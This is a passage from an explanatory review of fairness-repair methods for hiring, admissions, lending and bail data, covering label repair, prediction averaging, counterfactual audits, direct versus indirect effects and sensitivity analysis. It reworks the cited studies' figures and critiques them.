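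The rubric also fails when the bias concerns something it measures. Isley and colleagues added an advantage for business, economics and engineering majors, most of whom were men. The rubric models still treated male and female versions of an application alike, but once the advantage was large enough, the classes they selected had lower original scores than those selected with embeddings. A model can therefore pass an audit that changes only the applicant's gender and still favour the wrong applicants.

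### Correcting discrimination that did not happen

Prediction averaging did worse than the rubric even though it guarantees equal predictions for the male and female versions of an application. This happened because the embedding model scored the male version lower even before the researchers added any bias, by 0.64 points on average with a margin of error of 0.56. This gap looks like discrimination against men. With equal weights, averaging the two predictions would raise a typical man's score by 0.32 points and lower a typical woman's by the same amount.

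But the admissions officers do not seem to have discriminated against men. Among applicants with the same rubric measures, men's scores were 0.17 points higher than women's, a difference small enough to be due to chance. A model with the rubric measures as well as the embeddings showed almost no gap between the two versions. Isley and colleagues conclude that the embeddings missed relevant qualifications that were more common among women, such as aspects of past academic performance, and that the model used gender as a substitute for them. Averaging removed this substitute without adding the missing information, so it penalised women for being better qualified.

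Treatment effect repair could make the same mistake, because virtual twins uses the same two predictions but takes their difference instead of their average. Suppose a firm's records include 100 men and 100 women with identical recorded features. The job requires a skill that the records omit, and the employer fairly hires only the 40 women and 20 men who have it. The estimated effect of being female is then 20 percentage points for everyone. To equalise the hiring rates at 30 percent, the repair would wrongly take positive labels from ten women who have the skill and give them to ten men who lack it.

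Equal hiring rates after the repair would not reveal the error, and neither would a test on labels repaired in the same way. A larger data set would make the wrong estimate more precise without correcting it.

Audit studies prevent this error by randomising the features of the résumés. Researchers write the résumés themselves, so a skill that the forest leaves out can be more common in one age group only by chance. The fictitious applicants have no real qualities beyond what is on the page. Employers may assume that older applicants lack some skill, but acting on that assumption is part of the discrimination that the experiment measures.

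Even with this protection, doubts remain about work history and about how well the forest ranks individuals. A firm that estimates the effects from its own past applicants has no such protection.

### The combination that no study tests

None of these experiments tests treatment effect repair itself. The closest ones each lack part of it.

| Method | Compares a person's predictions in both groups | Changes labels | Tested on less biased labels |
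|---|---|---|---|
| Label repair in the age data | Yes | Yes | No |
| Prediction averaging | Yes | No | Yes |
| Noise correction and label flipping | No | Yes | Yes |
| FairLabel | No, uses only the prediction for the other group | Yes | Yes |

The results for noise correction varied so much between methods that one method's success is little evidence that another will work. Besides simulating discrimination among the younger applicants in the age data, researchers could fill the gap by adding Algorithm 1, massaging and random swaps to the comparison by Oliveira e Silva and colleagues, whose code is public. Their balanced bias adds positive labels in one group and removes them in the other, the pattern Algorithm 1 is designed to reverse. Their positive bias, which changes labels in only one group, would be a harder test.

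To adapt the comparison to a method that equalises rates, researchers would first have to randomise group membership and vary the strength of the bias, as in the simulation on the age data. This is because the groups' original rates in the existing data can be far apart, and in one data set they are 5 and 39 percent.

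## Records in which group membership was not randomised

An employer repairing its own hiring records cannot aim for equal callback rates, because one age group may be better qualified than the other. The number of labels to change depends on this unknown difference. Suppose the age data had come from an ordinary employer with the same numbers of applicants and callbacks. If both groups deserved equal rates, the repair would take 408 swaps. Each percentage point by which the younger group deserved a higher rate would reduce this by 88, so a deserved gap of two points would leave 232 swaps and a gap of 4.6 points would leave none. If the older applicants were better qualified, the repair would take more than 408 swaps.

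Choosing whose labels to change also becomes harder, because the effects of unrecorded qualifications can be mistaken for discrimination, as they were in the admissions model that Isley and colleagues studied.

The applicant pool may be a product of past discrimination. Fawkes and colleagues describe a firm that women know not to apply to. The firm might treat its few female applicants fairly, so comparing hires with applicants would show nothing wrong. Employers also see job performance only for the people they hired. Fawkes and colleagues found some kind of selection problem in 85 percent of the benchmark data sets they examined.

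### Direct and indirect effects of age

Even with complete records, an analyst has to decide which effects of age are unfair. Suppose that 100 younger and 100 older people apply to a firm, and that 60 of the younger and 20 of the older ones hold a recent software certificate. The firm calls them back at these rates:

| | Younger | Older |
|---|---|---|
| With the certificate | 50% | 40% |
| Without the certificate | 20% | 10% |
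| All applicants | 38% | 16% |

The total gap in callback rates is 22 percentage points. The direct effect of age accounts for 10 of them: older applicants' callback rate is 10 points lower than that of younger applicants with the same certificate status. If the firm treated older applicants as it treats younger ones, 26 of the 100 would get a callback. The other 12 points, from 26 to 38, are the indirect effect of fewer older applicants having the certificate.

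By the standard the firm applied to younger applicants, about ten of the 84 rejected older applicants should have had a callback if only the direct effect is unfair, and 22 if the indirect effect is unfair too. The lower figure seems right if the job requires the software. The higher one is easier to defend if the certificate has little to do with the work, or if the applicants are existing staff and the firm paid only for younger employees to take the course. The callback data are the same in all these cases, so they can't determine which figure is right.

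Label repair mixes the two effects. A virtual twin keeps the certificate status of the original, so the estimated effect is ten points for everyone. But Algorithm 1 continues until the overall rates are equal, which takes 11 swaps. Closing the gap separately among people with the certificate and people without it would take only about four swaps. This conflict hardly arises in the audit data, because random assignment gave both age groups nearly the same skills, although their work histories differed.

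If the firm's records did not include the certificate, virtual twins would estimate an effect of 22 points, and the whole gap would look like direct discrimination.

### Making Spanish more common among younger applicants

Sariola and colleagues imitate ordinary records by undoing part of the random assignment. In the age experiment, applicants who list Spanish get more callbacks, and the skill is equally common at every age by design. The researchers randomly delete older applicants with Spanish and younger applicants without it, while holding the callback rate of Spanish speakers constant, so that age has an indirect effect on callbacks through Spanish. In the most extreme sample, 90 percent of younger applicants and 10 percent of older ones list Spanish, a gap of 0.8.

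| EBR-trained classifier, Spanish gap of 0.8 | FPRD, recorded test labels | FPRD, repaired test labels | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forest | −0.08 | 0.145 | 0.225 |
| Network | −0.11 | 0.27 | 0.38 |

Both classifiers seem to disadvantage younger applicants on the recorded labels and older applicants on the repaired ones. One sentence about the network, in both versions of the paper, reverses the groups, but the reading given here follows from the definition of FPRD. Of the methods tested on repaired labels, repairing the training labels as well gives the lowest disparity, but it still favours younger applicants at a gap of 0.8. Sariola and colleagues take this as a reason to prefer audit data to statistical corrections.

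Whether the positive FPRDs show discrimination depends on how useful Spanish is in the job. If it is useful, younger applicants in this sample are better qualified on average. For example, if Spanish speakers deserved a callback rate five points higher than others, the younger group would deserve a rate four points higher than the older one. Algorithm 1 equalises the rates anyway, so it would remove callbacks from some younger applicants who deserved them. A classifier that gave higher scores to Spanish speakers would then look biased on the repaired labels.

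In the summary of the doctoral research, Sariola seems to describe the same kind of change as adding a "justified bias", a real difference in qualifications that a classifier ought to learn. The paper calls it selection bias, an artefact of how people came to be in the data. These descriptions lead to opposite judgements of the same classifier, and the callbacks cannot be used to tell which is right.

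The size of the change is also a problem, as it was in the main results. If a classifier's decisions stay the same, relabelling can move FPRD by at most the callback gap between the groups divided by the overall share of negative labels. If 16 percent of the sample received callbacks, the forest's change of 0.225 would require a gap of at least 19 percentage points, and the network's change of 0.38 would require at least 32 percentage points. The gap in the original data is 4.6 points. For the gap to reach 32 points, employers would have had to call back at least 32 percent of the younger applicants. Something besides the intended relabelling probably contributed to these figures.

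### Repairing past loan terms

Real lending records show how much the choice between total and direct effects can matter. *A Causal Framework to Measure and Mitigate Non-Binary Treatment Discrimination* (Majumdar, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) studies the terms of a loan, such as its size and length, instead of the yes-or-no decision. The equivalents in hiring would be salary and working hours.

*Repairing Discriminatory Labels with Individual Treatment Effect Estimates: Fairness Gains and Losses in AUC* fits a model that splits each borrower's record into a part explained by sex and the other features, and a remainder specific to that person. It then changes the person's sex, keeps the remainder and recomputes the loan terms. To estimate the total effect of sex on the loan terms, it lets the change of sex alter features such as income. To estimate the direct effect, it holds those features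 at their recorded values.

| Median change in women's loan amounts if treated as men | Total effect | Direct effect |
|---|---|---|
| New York mortgages | +$29,460 | +$6,650 |
| Texas mortgages | +$19,430 | +$2,670 |
| Home Credit | +7,886 rupees | −817 rupees |
| German Credit | +253 marks | +165 marks |

Most of the gap in the two mortgage data sets is indirect. In the Home Credit data, the total and direct effects have opposite signs, so repairing the total effect would make women's loans larger, while repairing the direct effect would make them slightly smaller.

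Majumdar and colleagues use the model to predict whether borrowers would repay on different terms, rather than automatically repairing the terms of the group with the smaller loans. They estimate that if men in the German data had received the terms of comparable women, 8 percent of the men who defaulted would have repaid, and 1 percent of the men who repaid would have defaulted. They conclude that the larger loans harmed some men, so they change the men's terms and replace the recorded repayment outcomes with predicted ones.

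The researchers evaluate the repaired data by the bank's expected loss and the borrowers' expected interest, and report no loss of accuracy. For men in the German data, expected loss falls by 19 percent and expected interest by 21 percent. For men in the Home Credit data, the reductions are 1.5 and 7 percent. But these measures favour smaller loans. The researchers calculate expected loss as the loan amount times the probability of default, so cutting the amount lowers the loss even if nobody becomes more likely to repay. Borrowers also pay less interest on a smaller loan, though some may have needed the larger one.

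The method assumes that the records contain every common cause of the features, the terms and the repayments. Majumdar and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption often fails, but they also point out that a lender could offer the new terms to a small group of borrowers and see whether they repay as predicted. This check is possible because a lender controls its own terms, but it is not available for age discrimination.

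### Changing a model's decisions

Anyone with access to a model can run it again with an applicant's age changed, whereas nobody can have a past employer reconsider the applicant at a different age. Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, uses such reruns to audit each decision separately. For the main test, Barach trains a logistic regression on Adult, a set of US census records, to predict incomes above $50,000. The model stands in for hiring software, and a positive prediction counts as advancing to the next stage.

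The audit scores each person twice, the second time with sex, race and an indicator for being 40 or over set to fixed reference values. It flags the decision if the two results differ. Barach then measures the effect of replacing the first result with the second in every flagged case. The table gives the selection ratio, the disadvantaged group's rate of favourable decisions divided by the advantaged group's. The COMPAS model predicts a favourable risk assessment instead of income.

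| | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Adult, women to men | 0.078 | 0.449 |
| Adult, non-white to white people | 0.386 | 0.582 |
| COMPAS, African American to white defendants | 0.645 | 0.703 |

All three ratios stay below 0.80, the threshold of the "four-fifths rule" that US regulators use to detect adverse impact. Barach explains that features such as education and weekly hours are correlated with sex and race. As in the certificate example, the correction removes the model's direct use of the protected attributes but leaves the indirect effects.

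Based on the published counts, roughly half of the rise in the ratio for women comes from rejecting more men. The original model advances 12.8 percent of people. The audit flags 8.0 percent of all decisions, of which 0.9 points are rejections that become approvals and 7.1 points are approvals that become rejections, so the share of people who advance falls to about 6.6 percent. Given the selection ratios, the rate for men drops from about 18 to 8 percent, while the rate for women rises only from about 1.4 to 3.6 percent.

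The correct ratio is also unclear. In the recorded incomes, 10.9 percent of women and 30.4 percent of men are above the threshold, a ratio of 0.36. The original model's decisions are much more lopsided than these labels, and the corrected decisions are slightly less so. Barach gives no accuracy figure for the corrected decisions and recommends sending flagged cases to a human reviewer instead of changing them automatically.

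Auditing the 5 percent of decisions with the largest shifts in score finds 55 percent of the people who would have advanced but for their protected attributes. Reviewing members of disadvantaged groups with the same effort finds only 6 percent of them. However, the audit identifies these people by rerunning the same model, so the result shows only how the model uses sex, race and age, not which past human decisions were discriminatory.

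A gentler approach is to average the two predictions, as Isley and colleagues did with admissions scores, so that each prediction moves by half the difference between the two versions. Arévalo and Oliva (2026) tested this in *CAFP* on three data sets with three types of model. The table shows the gap between the groups' rates of positive predictions, in percentage points, for four of the nine combinations.

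| Data, protected attribute and model | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, averaged | Gap, original | Gap, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex, logistic regression | 84.6% | 84.3% | 18.7 | 11.6 |
| Adult, sex, random forest | 84.1% | 84.5% | 19.3 | 18.4 |
| COMPAS, race, boosted trees | 66.2% | 65.6% | 18.2 | 14.1 |
| German Credit, age, logistic regression | 74.2% | 73.8% | 10.7 | 5.1 |

The largest loss of accuracy in any combination was about 0.6 points, for the boosted trees on COMPAS, slightly more than the 0.5 points in the paper's abstract. A stronger method, which sets the decision rules separately for each group, narrowed the gap for logistic regression on Adult to 9.1 points but lowered accuracy by 2.8 points. All these accuracies are measured against the recorded labels, so they do not show how well the models would do on unbiased ones.

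Label repair may work poorly on records such as Adult, where sex was not randomised. The forest on Adult gave men positive predictions far more often than women, and averaging hardly narrowed this gap, which means that changing the recorded sex had little effect on its predictions. Other features, such as education and marital status, are correlated with sex, so the forest can use them instead. Virtual twins based on such a forest would find small effects for almost everyone, and their ranking would depend heavily on noise. Arévalo and Oliva prove that averaging removes the gap completely if the other features are independent of the protected attribute. Random assignment nearly guarantees this independence, but it rarely holds in ordinary records.

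### How strong a hidden factor would have to be

None of these methods can correct for a relevant factor missing from the records. In a sensitivity analysis, researchers instead calculate how strong such a factor would have to be to explain a finding away.

Byun, Sam and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Fairness under Unobserved Confounding*, examined whether COVID-19 patients who would die without the drug Paxlovid were equally likely to receive it, whatever their race. Doctors may have known facts about their patients that the records omit, and these could have affected both who got the drug and who was likely to die. The researchers used deaths from before the drug was available to estimate each patient's risk of death without it.

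They express the influence of the missing information as a number, γ (gamma). Among patients with the same recorded features, some would survive without the drug and others would not. Byun and colleagues assume that

1/γ ≤ (chance of treatment for those who would survive) / (chance of treatment for those who would die) ≤ γ

A γ of 1 means that doctors had no relevant information beyond the records. A γ of 1.2 means that hidden information could make one kind of patient up to 20 percent more likely than the other to get the drug. For each γ, the researchers calculate the lowest and highest treatment rates compatible with the data.

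With no limit on γ, the ranges were too wide to be useful, partly because few patients die. With a limit, Black patients who would die without treatment had a clearly lower treatment rate than comparable white patients up to γ = 1.11, and than comparable Asian patients up to γ = 1.21. To judge whether a hidden factor could be that strong, the researchers calculated the same kind of ratio for diabetes, a known risk factor in the records, and got 1.09. A hidden factor would therefore need more influence than diabetes to explain either gap. The margin is narrow for the comparison with white patients, and the conclusion depends heavily on the choice of diabetes as the benchmark.

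A rough version of this calculation shows how much the age experiment gains from randomisation. When deaths are rare, each group's range runs from about its recorded treatment rate divided by γ to that rate multiplied by γ. If callback rates of 18.7 and 14.0 percent had come from ordinary records, the same rule would make the two ranges meet at

γ = √(18.7 / 14.0) = 1.16

where both include 16.2 percent. An unrecorded qualification that raised younger applicants' callbacks by 16 percent and lowered older applicants' by a similar proportion could explain the entire gap. That is a modest influence for something like recent experience or a personal recommendation.

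Fawkes and colleagues developed a more general tool for assessing how data errors could affect a fairness test. The analyst draws a diagram of how the errors might arise and sets a limit on how common they are. A program then searches for the smallest and largest disparity compatible with the data. For a classifier trained on Adult, they allowed up to 5 percent of the labels to be wrong and up to 5 percent of the population to be missing. In the worst case, the larger of the group gaps in true and false positive rates could reach the highest value possible.

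Women with high incomes make up only about 3.6 percent of the Adult records, so an error rate of 5 percent could in principle affect every one of them. The classifier's true positive rate for women could then be almost anything.

Such extreme errors are unlikely, and further assumptions narrow the range. On COMPAS, assuming that errors in the labels don't depend on a defendant's other features reduced the range for one error rate to a single value. But a precise answer based on a false assumption is misleading, so Fawkes and colleagues recommend starting with as few assumptions as possible and adding more one at a time. An employer repairing its own records could follow this advice by repeating the repair with different values for the deserved gap in callback rates and reporting the full range of FPRDs.

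### Bail reviews as a substitute for an audit

The bail decisions that Sariola plans to study could come closer to an audit. In the US, a judge may require a defendant to put up money, called a bond, to be released before trial, and has only about one to three minutes per decision. Some defendants ask for a review, after which the court may change the amount. Sariola plans to compare cases in which the court changed the amount with cases in which it did not, and to treat a change as a sign that the first decision seemed unfair.

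Unlike hiring records, these contain two decisions about the same person, so they could offer some evidence about which individual decisions were wrong.

The plan assumes that the first decisions are not inherently discriminatory, because judges make them under time pressure. But time pressure could make judges rely more on stereotypes. Sariola and colleagues themselves note that hiring bias can arise when reviewers have too many résumés to read.

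A larger difficulty is that the reviewing court may be biased too. Suppose judges set the bond too high for 30 of 100 defendants in each of two groups, and all of them ask for a review. If the court lowers 20 of the excessive bonds in one group and ten in the other, the first group will appear from the records to have suffered twice as many unfair decisions, even though the judges treated both groups equally and the court disadvantaged the second. The court may also change some bonds because of new information, such as proof of a job, which would not make the original decisions unfair.

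Defendants with good lawyers may also be more likely to ask for a review, so the reviewed cases may not represent the rest. A court could reduce both problems by having several judges reconsider a random sample of all bonds without seeing the original amount or the defendant's race.
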